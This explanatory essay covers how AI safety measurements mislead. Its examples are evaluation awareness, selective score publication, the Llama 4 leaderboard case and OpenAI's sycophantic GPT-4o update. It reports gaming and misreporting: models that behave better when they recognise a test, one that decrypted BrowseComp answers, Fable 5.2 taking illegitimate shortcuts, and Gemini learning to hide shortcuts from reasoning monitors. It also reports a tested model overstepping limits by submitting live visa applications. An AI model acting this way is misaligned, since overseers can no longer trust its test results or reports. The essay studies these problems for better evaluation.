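The rules for disclosing AI incidents are changing. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US government website after a practice version of the form failed to load. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a White House task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately and put an official in charge of designing a process for it. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) still described companies in *AI Goes Off Script* as deciding how, when and what to report. Banks using their own models under the 1996 rules have had much less choice, because they must formally count exceptions every quarter.

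## When the AI model responds to the measurement

If a language model refuses dangerous requests in tests but grants some of them in ordinary use, its measured failure rate will be too low, even if the test is large and the judge makes no mistakes.

One possible cause is evaluation awareness, which means that the model recognises, whether or not it says so, that it is in a test and not in real use (deployment). The term doesn't imply that the model is conscious or that it acts on this recognition. Evaluation awareness distorts a safety score only if the model also behaves differently in tests.

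### How recognition distorts a failure rate

Suppose that a model takes a share d of tests to be tests, and also takes a share f of real conversations to be tests. It misbehaves at a rate of t when it takes a conversation for a test and at a rate of r when it takes the user to be real. Its overall failure rates are then

in tests: d × t + (1 − d) × r,

in real use: f × t + (1 − f) × r.

Subtracting the first from the second gives the error in the score:

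real rate − test rate = (d − f) × (r − t).

Suppose a model recognizes 80 percent of tests as tests and mistakes 20 percent of real requests for tests. If it never fails when it thinks it is being tested, and fails 1 percent of the time when it thinks a request is real, it fails on 0.2 percent of tests and 0.8 percent of real requests. The measured failure rate is then a quarter of the real one. If the model behaves the same in both cases, the score is accurate however easily the model recognizes tests. If it behaves worse when it thinks it is being tested, the score overstates the real failure rate. These results assume that tests and real requests are otherwise alike, which they seldom are.

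Adding more tests is an inefficient remedy. Normally, 12,000 tests without a failure put a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.025 percent on the failure rate. If the model recognizes 80 percent of them as tests, only 2,400 show how it behaves with users it classifies as real, and the bound for those users rises to 0.125 percent. If it recognizes 99 percent, 120 useful tests remain and the bound is 2.5 percent.

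### Asking the model

The simplest way to measure whether a model recognizes tests is to show it a transcript and ask whether it comes from one. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They reported the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic tasks, in which the model takes actions instead of just chatting.

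*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updates this method. It uses 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. A model reads each transcript and answers up to five questions, such as whether a user or a grader is likely to receive the output. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to an evaluation, so four out of five gives 0.8.

Needham and colleagues asked every model the same five questions. Li and colleagues found that questions suited to one model can work little better than chance on another, so they wrote 20 questions and used a fifth of the transcripts to find the best combination for each model.

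They tested 12 models, which scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best within each of the three commercial families:

| Developer | Lowest AUROC | Newest model's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |

Anthropic's figures run from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to Claude Opus 4.6, a large one, so that rise is not due to time alone. A model that correctly sorted 80 percent of the tests and 80 percent of the real conversations would have an AUROC of about 0.89, assuming that both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width. The example above uses these values for d and f. Developers have since replaced all three top scorers with newer models, which probably do better.

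Part of what looks like recognition is a reaction to writing style. Li and colleagues had six models judge real conversations in which different models had written the answers. Which model wrote the answers accounted for 11.25 percent of the variation in scores, and every judge found the conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the most lifelike. The effect persisted when the judging model rewrote up to nine of the last messages. This matters for OpenAI's deployment simulation because the earlier answers in its real conversations come from another model.

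Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on how well models recognise tests unprompted, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so without being asked. But the bound holds only if the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked. The question itself may also make the model more likely to classify a conversation as a test. AUROC corrects for this only if the effect is about the same for tests and real conversations.

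### Reading the model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can count how often that reasoning mentions a test. The count is a lower bound on recognition, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The two methods can even show opposite trends, with recognition rising by one and falling by the other.

The UK government's AI Security Institute used both on three Claude models in early 2026. Anthropic published the results in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report on testing that it released with the model.

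| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned a test without prompting | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Recognised a single conversation as a test when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Picked out the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |

Opus 4.6 recognised tests more often than either of the older models but mentioned them only about a fifth as often, so counting mentions alone would make it seem much less aware of tests than they were. Anthropic also found in its own checks that the model was good at telling tests from real use but not consistently open about it.

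### Examining internal activity

Researchers with access to a model's internals needn't rely on what it writes. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave six open-weight models 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. For each model, they averaged the difference in activations between paired prompts to get a direction, then scored new prompts by their position along it. At the best layer of each model, this score separated benchmark questions from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7.

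The internal score barely predicted what the models wrote. GPT-5.4 graded 3,000 answers from each of the six models for signs of awareness and found none in at least 93.9 percent of them. The correlation between the internal score and these grades stayed below 0.19, and for four of the models it was no higher than with a random direction. Heidari and colleagues had told the grader to choose the lower grade when in doubt, so it may have missed some hints. Still, pushing the activations towards the "evaluator" side made the models mention tests more often, which suggests that the direction is related to the recognition of tests.

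Apparent evaluation awareness may have more to do with a prompt's layout than its purpose. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* varied the two separately and found that internal scores of evaluation awareness mostly respond to the structured format of benchmark questions. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect when they asked open-weight models directly about a transcript's purpose. Google's Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 0.676 on ordinary transcripts but only 0.508 when format no longer revealed the purpose, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

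This objection is serious for somebody who wants to know whether models understand their situation, but it matters less for a safety score. If a model is more careful with neatly formatted questions than with rambling ones, the score will be wrong whether or not the model recognizes that it is being tested.

Instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, seems to improve a model's ability to recognize tests more than greater size does. Among the 37 models that Nayan and colleagues tested, it raised the AUROC within a model family by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size raised it by about 0.07. The best of these models reached 0.714, below the 0.819 that Needham and colleagues reported for people.

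### The assessment that Apollo declined to give

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic also gave access to Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception and similar behaviour. Apollo received an early version on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. In a summary it co-wrote for Anthropic's system card, Apollo said it had found no egregious misalignment but had seen the model often mention tests. It thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take a long time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment and said its testing should not count for or against the model.

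Papers on evaluation awareness now cite this as a case where a model's awareness of being tested kept an evaluator from assessing it. Heidari and colleagues write that Apollo declined because this awareness made its tests unreliable. That is fair, but time was also part of the reason, and Apollo didn't say that a valid test was impossible.

Apollo saw the model mention testing but gave no rate. The 2.3 percent in the table comes from the UK institute, which spent three working days looking for sabotage of AI safety research and found none. The institute was willing to report that result, but warned that the model might behave differently when a real opportunity arose. The two organisations used different tests and possibly different versions of the model, which may explain why Apollo saw many more mentions of testing than the UK institute did.

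Unlike JPMorgan's Model Review Group, which approved a model despite open questions, Apollo produced no result that anyone could mistake for reassurance.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Models' recognition of tests has affected some scores. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. BrowseComp is meant to measure how well a model finds obscure information on the web, so those correct answers were not evidence of that skill.

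Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, changed models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of being tested. This also changed the models' behaviour on safety tasks, but not always in the same direction. A model that recognises a test may try to pass it, or it may help with a harmful request because nothing real seems to be at stake. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, say that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

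Other studies find that models refuse more often when their reasoning mentions a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports that these studies link such mentions to inflated safety scores. But mentions and refusals could go together even if neither caused the other, because a crude request for bomb-making instructions both looks like a test and is easy to refuse.

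An experiment can rule this out by adding or removing the mention while keeping the request the same. Knecht and colleagues did this in 2026 with open-weight reasoning models. According to the summary in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the change had at most small effects on the models' answers. The same paper cites an earlier experiment by Schoen and colleagues in which editing the reasoning did change how often models took covert actions. The two results could both be right, because covert actions are rarer and more deliberate than ordinary answers.

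The experiment by Knecht and colleagues also shows only that written mentions of a test have little effect in these models. It leaves r − t, the effect of recognition itself, largely unknown, because deleting a sentence about a test doesn't delete the recognition. The recognition may still influence the answer without appearing in the reasoning, which is a real possibility given the weak link that Heidari and colleagues found between internal activity and written mentions.

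Nayan and colleagues instead changed what they told the models. They gave harmful requests to 35 open-weight models, and another model judged how often the 35 complied.

| Framing | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Original request | 18.0% |
| "This is a real situation" | 12.2% |
| "A grader will assess your response" | 13.2% |

Mentioning a grader made the models safer, as one would expect if they behave well for tests. But telling them the situation was real made them slightly safer still, so perhaps they were responding to any hint that their answer mattered. Calling the situation hypothetical had the opposite effect in some models, and raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one small model, Qwen2-7B. Only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing differed significantly from the original, so most of these models did not react much.

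Newer models may react more to being measured. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task that tempts a model to take an illegitimate shortcut. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when an added sentence said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. The drop may not be as large on other tasks, because this was a couple of days' work and peralice chose the most telling change from an earlier set of experiments. Fable 5.2 also exploited a flaw in an ordinary programming benchmark, so its good behaviour in obvious traps was a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

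OpenAI found a gap in the other direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models working on long tasks responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles they ought to respect, both in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests, so their scores understated how safe they were.

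Telling a model what a test was for changed its success rate a great deal, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the rate in opposite directions. Telling it only that it was in a test made no significant difference. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrong had the largest gaps between tests and real use. This makes sense if a model tries to do what it thinks the tester wants. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would otherwise heed.

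The equation above treats t as a single rate, but a model's behaviour in a test may depend on which test it thinks it is taking. Averaging over many tests could then give an effect close to zero even if the effect on individual tests was large. This could explain some of the disagreement between studies.

In December, OpenAI put more weight on the danger of flattering results. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a summary of coverage by The Decoder, reports that the company says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. Such a model may give the answers that evaluators expect. OpenAI therefore also monitors models during training and internal use, and uses automated agents to look for misbehaviour. The news item gives no figures for how much the answers change, so it doesn't overturn the November finding.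 The two findings can both be true if a model tries to give the answers testers want but sometimes misjudges what those are.

Developers do publish figures on how often models recognize tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes one from the system card of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model's internal activity suggested that it believed it was being tested and that this belief influenced a choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 percent. But the card gives little information about whether those choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much. Without this information, cheema argues, readers can't tell how far to adjust the safety results, or even in which direction.

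### The penalty in Gemini 4 Argon's training

A measure can also change a model through training, even if the model never recognises a test. Developers train models partly by rewarding some behaviours and penalising others. If a measure of misbehaviour becomes part of the penalty, training reinforces whatever lowers the measure, whether or not the model behaves better.

In October 2026, Google described an accident of this kind in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google meant to penalize the model for taking shortcuts, but in one training run Google mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

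The penalty had made the reasoning a worse guide to what the model did, although somebody who read only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

One accidental run would be weak evidence on its own, but researchers had already produced the same effect on purpose. Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised a model during training whenever a second model detected misbehaviour in its reasoning. The penalised model kept misbehaving but wrote reasoning that looked innocent.

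The Google case is more like UBS's thin hedges than JPMorgan's efforts to lower a risk figure. The hedges hid a danger, apparently without anyone intending it. Nobody at Google wanted the model to hide its shortcuts either, and the model need not have planned to, whereas people at JPMorgan set out to lower the figure.

### Calm data or something else

A test that a model can distinguish from real use resembles UBS's five years of calm data in that both measurements took place under unusual conditions, but the remedies differ. UBS could have added a housing slump to its scenarios, and doing so would not have changed how its securities behaved. An AI tester who adds a harsher scenario may only make the test easier for the model to recognise. Anthropic's system card reports that Opus 4.6 sometimes raised the possibility that it was in a test when a problem seemed impossible or its working environment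 seemed broken.

Kaplan's experiments give a better example of calm data. He trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A company that tests the model with reasoning on and then switches reasoning off to save money will see behaviour that the test never sampled. This can happen without the model recognising that it is being tested, and testing both settings would reveal the problem.

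"Gaming" is a better name when recognizing a test improves a model's score without reducing the risk, as with the BrowseComp answers and, on peralice's evidence, Fable 5.2's shortcuts. The name fits whether or not a model has intentions. But neither name suits the six OpenAI models, which looked less safe in tests than in real use. Their tests measured how the models behave when they misunderstand what somebody wants, not how they behave in real use.

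Traders also respond to VaR, as JPMorgan's did, and if many banks sell because their VaRs have risen, the sales can push prices down. But the holdings themselves don't react to the calculation, so the Senate subcommittee could fairly compare JPMorgan's old and new VaR models. Comparing two safety tests in the same way would reveal that a developer had switched to an easier one, but not that the AI model had recognised both as tests and changed its behaviour.

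A comparison with real use can do that, if the situations are similar enough. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI has begun to directly track the gap between the two. It can do this because it has records of real use, which outside evaluators such as Apollo generally lack.

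## Llama 4 and the choice of which scores to publish

A score can mislead even when a model behaves the same way in a test as in use, because the developer may test many versions and choose which result to publish. In April 2025, Meta publicised a leaderboard score for a version of Llama 4 that it never released.

Meta launched two models that weekend, Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick. It announced that Maverick had scored 1417 on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena (now called Arena), which put it second, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), researchers then read in Meta's fine print that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had "optimized for conversationality". The downloadable Maverick was a different version.

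LMArena published more than 2,000 contests between the experimental version and other models. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. When LMArena adjusted for style, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. The released Maverick, which LMArena tested separately, came 32nd. The fall in rank makes the difference look larger than it was, because neighbouring models often have very close scores.

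Meta had not broken any explicit rule or completely hidden the substitution. In the launch post, quoted by the independent researcher Simon Willison, Meta's head of generative AI attributed the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version". LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained the models on test questions.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was publicly criticising his new boss at the time, but his claim about the different models agrees with Meta's own fine print.

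### How votes become a score

A user of Chatbot Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. LMArena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which also ranks players in sports and online games. It gives each model i a strength πᵢ, such that

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

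Suppose models A, B and C have strengths of 6, 2 and 1. A beats B 75 percent of the time and B beats C 67 percent of the time. A should then beat C 86 percent of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly. LMArena finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to a scale on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of contests, and a lead of 17 points about 52 percent.

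The votes measure people's preferences rather than the safety of the answers. Someone who asks for dangerous instructions may well vote for the model that provides them. The Llama 4 case is therefore not an example of a failed safety test, but developers have much the same freedom to choose which safety scores they publish.

### Private versions and unequal data

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million contests involving 243 models and found that LMArena let companies test unreleased versions under code names, see the scores in private, and withdraw any version they chose. Shortly before the Llama 4 launch, Meta had 27 such versions on the main leaderboard, or 43 including the leaderboard for image tasks. Google had ten, and academic laboratories had none.

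Companies also learn from the prompts. A company that runs its own model for the leaderboard receives every prompt the model gets, so it collects more data when the model appears in more contests. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2 percent of all the data and OpenAI 20.4 percent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 percent.

To measure how much this data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of training data. The copy trained on no Arena data won 23.5 percent of its contests on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the leaderboard. The copy trained on 70 percent Arena data won 49.9 percent, but it scored slightly lower than the first copy on MMLU, a general exam (65.9 against 66.5 percent). The extra data had therefore made the model better at pleasing Arena users but not more knowledgeable.

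LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, and that its results don't show what would happen on the live leaderboard. That is a fair objection to the size of the gain, but 7.3 percent of the live prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

A company with 27 scores can gain from publishing the best one even if all 27 versions are equally good. Every score contains some luck, because it depends on which users happened to vote, and the version with the highest score has usually been lucky. If N equally good versions have a true score of μ, and chance moves each measured score by a standard deviation of σ, the expected best score is

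μ + σ × m(N),

where m(N) is the average maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0 for one draw, 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

Singh and colleagues measured the luck directly by entering the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a 95% margin of about ±20 points, so σ was about 10. For a true score of 1200, the formula gives the following results.

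| Equally good versions tested | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1200 |
| 2 | 1206 |
| 10 | 1215 |
| 27 | 1220 |
| 50 | 1222 |

In practice, the versions also differ in quality, so picking the best score partly picks a better model. Suppose the true scores of the 27 versions vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, in addition to the 10-point standard deviation from luck. The best measured score will be about 45 points above the average version. Roughly 36 of those points come from higher quality and nine from luck.

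LMArena's defence rests on the part of the gain that is real. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the leaderboard helps companies find their best models, and that a good benchmark should do so. It puts the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says this gain disappears as new votes come in. It does shrink. If a released model collects as many new votes as it had before, and the score counts both equally, the gain from luck halves.

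The simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives much larger gains, about 50 points for 20 versions in one passage and about 100 for ten in another. LMArena says its critics chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. By the formula above, a gain of 11 points from 50 tests implies a σ of about 5, and a gain of 50 points from 20 tests implies about 27. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the simulation seems to include real differences between versions, whereas LMArena's estimate covers only luck.

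Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Many of the critics disclose that they work for Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard, and LMArena depends on people trusting its rankings. LMArena says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024, that any company may enter as many versions as there is room for, and that Cohere itself tested nine. That is a better defence against the charge of secrecy than against the charge of unfairness, because few small laboratories have 27 versions to enter. LMArena also puts the share of open models at 40.9 percent, against the 8.8 percent it says its critics reported. Singh and colleagues list fully open-source models at 8.9 percent and other open-weight models at 29.7 percent, which add up to 38.6 percent, so the two sides disagree little about the data.

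The argument that testing finds better models holds only if the company releases the version that won. Meta released a different version, so its users didn't get the answers that voters had preferred. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) now requires a company that enters an unreleased model to confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model. If the two differ, Arena removes the entry until it can retest the model. It also marks scores from private testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

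Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to do more, by publishing every score permanently, including those of private versions, and limiting each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. Arena still allows a company several private versions and still shows their results only to that company.

### Choosing among safety scores

Luck can make a safety score look better in the same way. Suppose a developer runs a 500-prompt safety test on 20 versions of a model, each of which truly fails on 2 percent of prompts. The versions will fail ten times on average, but if the failures are independent, the best one will fail only about five times, and the developer can publish its failure rate of about 1 percent. Luck has less effect on a larger test. With 12,000 prompts, the best of the 20 would still have a failure rate of about 1.8 percent.

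A developer can also choose which benchmarks to report, and this doesn't depend on luck. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow a model's general ability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score that combined its results on 12 tests of abilities such as mathematics and reading. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. On every benchmark in the table, a higher score is supposed to mean a safer model.

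| Benchmark | What earns a higher score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in conversation | 79% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 62% |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting attacks | −28% to −43% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
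| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −81% to −88% |

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measure capability. A developer that reports ETHICS and TruthfulQA can show steady progress on safety merely by training larger models, even though larger models tend to look less safe on sycophancy and WMDP. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

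An improvement can be real even when the correlation is high. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users, whatever caused the change. But the developer can't infer that its safety work caused the improvement, or that other dangers have fallen too. The WMDP result is also close to true by definition, since a model with more knowledge of biology will have more knowledge of dangerous biology.

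The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier and range from very small to fairly large. Differences in ability dominate in such a mixed group, so the correlations could be weaker among today's leading models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that strict refusal and truthfulness vary separately, which supports the broader point that safety benchmarks measure several different things.

Careful labelling by a benchmark's creators doesn't prevent misuse either. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one set of ambiguous questions and another set whose answers can be worked out from the text. The second set is only for comparison, and scores on it have a 77 percent correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind nevertheless cited results from the second set as evidence of safety.

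### Tests that outsiders run

Outside testers can take most of these choices away from developers. Gray Swan's researchers write the benchmarks for its hazard tracker, keep the questions private, run the tests on new releases and publish every result. By early December 2026 the tracker had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Because the tests come after release, the developer chose the version using other results and can't have picked it for a lucky score on these.

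Unflattering scores then appear beside the flattering ones. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs on ordinary tasks, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. But the benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse cover 54 models each, while the one for cheating covers 20, so a reader can't compare every pair of models on every hazard.

The research non-profit FAR.AI takes a similar approach to safeguards against misuse. Developers have usually compared a new model's safeguards with those of its predecessor, which shows whether the safeguards have improved but not whether they are better than a competitor's. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four leading models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get past each one's safeguards reliably. The costs differed more than a hundredfold, and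 two of the models withstood every attack in the test.

The results depend on which attacks FAR.AI included. FAR.AI expects skilled attackers to find more weaknesses than its tools did, and it cautions that the leaderboard shows only a minimum level of weakness and that a good result does not show a model is safe.

### What banks and developers may choose, and who checks

Banks under the 1996 rules also had a choice of measures, but more followed from it.

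| | What the party measured can choose | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank reporting VaR | Its risk model and past data, within limits | A supervisor, who counts exceptions | A higher capital requirement |
| Developer on Arena | Which of its private versions to release | Arena and its users | Removal until a new test |
| Developer publishing its own safety scores | The tests, the version and the results | Anyone able to repeat the test | Mostly damage to its reputation |

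Too many exceptions could raise a bank's capital requirement by up to a third, on a scale set in advance. Meta faced no comparable penalty, although the episode did have consequences inside the company. *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’* (Small, 2026) quotes LeCun as saying that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization". By then Llama 4 had also disappointed as a product, so the leaderboard score was probably only part of the reason.

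Meta's substitution resembles a bank calculating VaR for one portfolio while holding another, which backtesting would tend to expose. Yet JPMorgan's supervisor missed the bank's change of model in 2012, while outsiders noticed Meta's substitution within days. Meta had disclosed it, though obscurely, and anybody could download Maverick and compare it with the leaderboard's version. A closed model is harder to check this way. Singh and colleagues note that nothing guaranteed that the leaderboard's version was the one a company sold to its customers.

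## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a release backed by good scores

In April 2025, the month Llama 4 launched, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version had done well in OpenAI's tests and in trials with users, and the scores seem to have been genuine. Three days after completing the release, OpenAI began to withdraw the update because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

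Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. A sycophantic chatbot may drop a correct answer when the user objects, but the April update had wider problems. OpenAI's second account of it, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a milder example in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. A user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

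### What changed in training

OpenAI's training reward combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

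OpenAI hasn't published the weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' approval scores the honest answer 0.6 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on users' approval | Honest answer's reward | Flattering answer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
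| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The honest answer stays ahead after one change that moves 0.2 of the weight, but a second such change puts the flattering answer ahead. Each change would look harmless in a separate test. OpenAI tested many of its changes separately and says each had looked beneficial.

### What the tests and trials measured

OpenAI tested the new version on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results "generally looked good". Its safety tests mostly concerned malicious users, though they also covered questions about topics such as suicide. None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, discouraged it. Some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the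 launch process. The good scores therefore gave almost no information about whether the model had become more sycophantic.

The A/B tests, in which OpenAI gave the new version to some users and compared their behaviour with that of everyone else, were misleading. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use. If users like flattery, a more flattering model gets better ratings and is preferred more often. OpenAI had also just added the ratings to the training, so the tests partly checked whether the model had learned to earn good ratings. UBS had a similar problem when it based both its risk models and its hedges on the same calm period.

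According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many candidate versions, picked the few with the best intelligence and safety scores, and tested them with users. OpenAI chose a version known internally as HH. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

There is reason not to treat frequent return visits as evidence that a model is good for people. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more.

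A small trial can also miss harm to a vulnerable minority. Later in 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial with 10,000 users would include about seven such people, and their experience would barely affect an average rating.

### Why OpenAI released it anyway

Experienced staff also talk to each new model before launch, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said this version felt slightly off. OpenAI says the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on these impressions. It released the update because users in the trial had liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

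Hill and Valentino-DeVries, drawing on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describe a clearer warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the newspaper that the team thought HH seemed off. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if this discussion stayed out of the formal test results. But if the employees are right, the people who approved the launch could have learned about the problem by asking the team.

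### A missing measure or a bad rule

One explanation for the release is that OpenAI had no measure of sycophancy and needed a new test. Another is that its decision process gave favourable numbers more weight than the judgement of experienced staff. In that case, OpenAI would need to change who or what can stop a launch.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This explains why the model changed but not why OpenAI released it. The account of 2 May explained both.

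The rule for deciding whether to launch seems to me a more important failure than the missing sycophancy test. The missing test is easier to accept as an explanation, because such tests already existed, including one Anthropic had developed in 2022. But a poor score might not have stopped the launch. OpenAI says that at the time it used its tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block releases, and it could have treated sycophancy the same way, as something to improve later.

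Giving the testers a veto would also block some good updates. Suppose that one update in ten is bad, and that testers object to eight in ten bad updates and three in ten good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would object to 8 bad ones and 27 good ones, so about three-quarters of their objections would be false alarms. A short delay could still be worthwhile, because investigating an objection would do little harm compared with releasing a bad update to the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, too few to estimate how often the testers were right.

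OpenAI changed both things, at least on paper. It said that it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or qualitative and the user trials looked good. It planned an optional early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback, and said that it would announce even subtle updates. (It hadn't announced the April one in advance because it expected little to change.)

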